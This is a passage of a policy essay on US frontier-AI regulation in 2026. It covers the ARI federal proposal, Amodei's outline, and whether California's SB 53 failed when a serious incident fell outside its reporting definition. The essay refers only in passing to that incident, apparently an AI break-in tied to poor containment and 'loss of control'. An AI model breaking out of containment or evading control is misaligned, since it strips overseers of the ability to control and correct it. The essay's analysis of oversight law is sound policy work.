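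AI safety groups split over this trade. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft, while Anton Leicht argued that it would start to build the federal capacity the country needs. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a different bargain. The federal government would set minimum standards and examine developers itself. Companies that comply with the federal rules would also satisfy any equivalent or weaker state rule, but states could still set stricter ones. The plan would cover only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. It would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The plan goes beyond light regulation, since the government could also halt a company's work for 72 hours in an emergency and ask a court for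 longer.

None of these plans has become law. Barmann reported on November 16 that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic. In June, House Democrats had signaled strong opposition to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, partly to avoid giving Republicans a victory before the midterm elections. Democrats then won both houses and will take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Any bill this Congress hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

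The federal government may already be regulating frontier AI more heavily than either California or Congress has approved. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models, using criteria it has not specified. The executive order that President Trump signed in June set up only voluntary testing of models before release, and Dean Ball criticized it at the time as the groundwork for licensing. If ARI is right, this fits the forecast by defenders of light rules that a government without them will eventually adopt clumsier ones. But this is only one case, and the administration had other reasons to act, such as the hacking abilities of the newest models.

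Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for more than transparency. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan is still only an outline, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios (December 2026). A compulsory wait would cause much the same delay whether or not the stronger model was dangerous, so Amodei has to justify it by the size of the danger rather than by claiming low regret.

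### Failure or first step

A harsher reading of 2026 is that SB 53 imposed little burden because it required almost nothing, and that a light burden doesn't justify a law if it changes nothing when an incident happens. The first serious incident fell outside the law's reporting duty, and the information came instead from the victim, the company itself and a subpoena under general consumer law. Anyone who read the law's definition of a reportable incident in 2025 could have predicted that a break-in without casualties would not count.

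A more generous view is that the law is a deliberate beginning. Ziosi, Singer and their coauthors called SB 53 "a critical first step" in a review the Carnegie Endowment published in November. The law leaves companies to design their own precautions and gives government bodies a way to check them. The researchers want California to build capacity for independent evaluation, ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. They know the subject well, but several have close ties to the field. Since working on the review, one has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised them, has moved to OpenAI.

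Events partly support this view. Within three months of the attack, a company that had lobbied against SB 53 was asking for a stronger version, and three federal agencies had written a definition that covers what happened. But people learned mostly from the attack itself and from those who talked about it, so SB 53 deserves only part of the credit. Its clearest contributions were a specific text that critics could propose to amend and a framework that the Midas Project could hold OpenAI to.

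In the earlier worked example, where the chance of a large risk is 10 percent, light rules that prevent no damage directly are still worth having if they give a timely warning more than one time in ten. One miss would normally be weak evidence of how often the rules give a warning, but this one is stronger evidence because the same wording would exclude the same event again. Until California changes the definition, the reporting duty has almost no chance of giving a warning about break-ins that injure nobody.

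SB 53 has other channels that might have worked. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and employees can report dangers to the Attorney General. Both are confidential, so OpenAI may have disclosed poor containment months before July, or its summaries may have contained nothing useful. If it did disclose the problem, nobody acted on it, and more expert staff would help more than a broader definition.

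The kinder reading also depends on how quickly the correction comes. California laws normally take effect on January 1 after they pass, so an amendment adopted in 2027 would apply from January 2028, almost 18 months after the attack. Legislators need a two-thirds vote to make a law effective immediately. New York may be able to move faster, because its Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements by regulation once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

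The harsher critics are most convincing about the definition, which saved developers very little money. Even on the invented figures above, reporting every loss of control would cost each company about half a million dollars a year, and less for companies that already investigate such events. Concern about burdens on small firms can't explain the definition, since hardly any small firm trains a model above the threshold. California will publish its first anonymized summary of critical safety incidents in 2027, and the present wording allows it to leave out the Hugging Face case.
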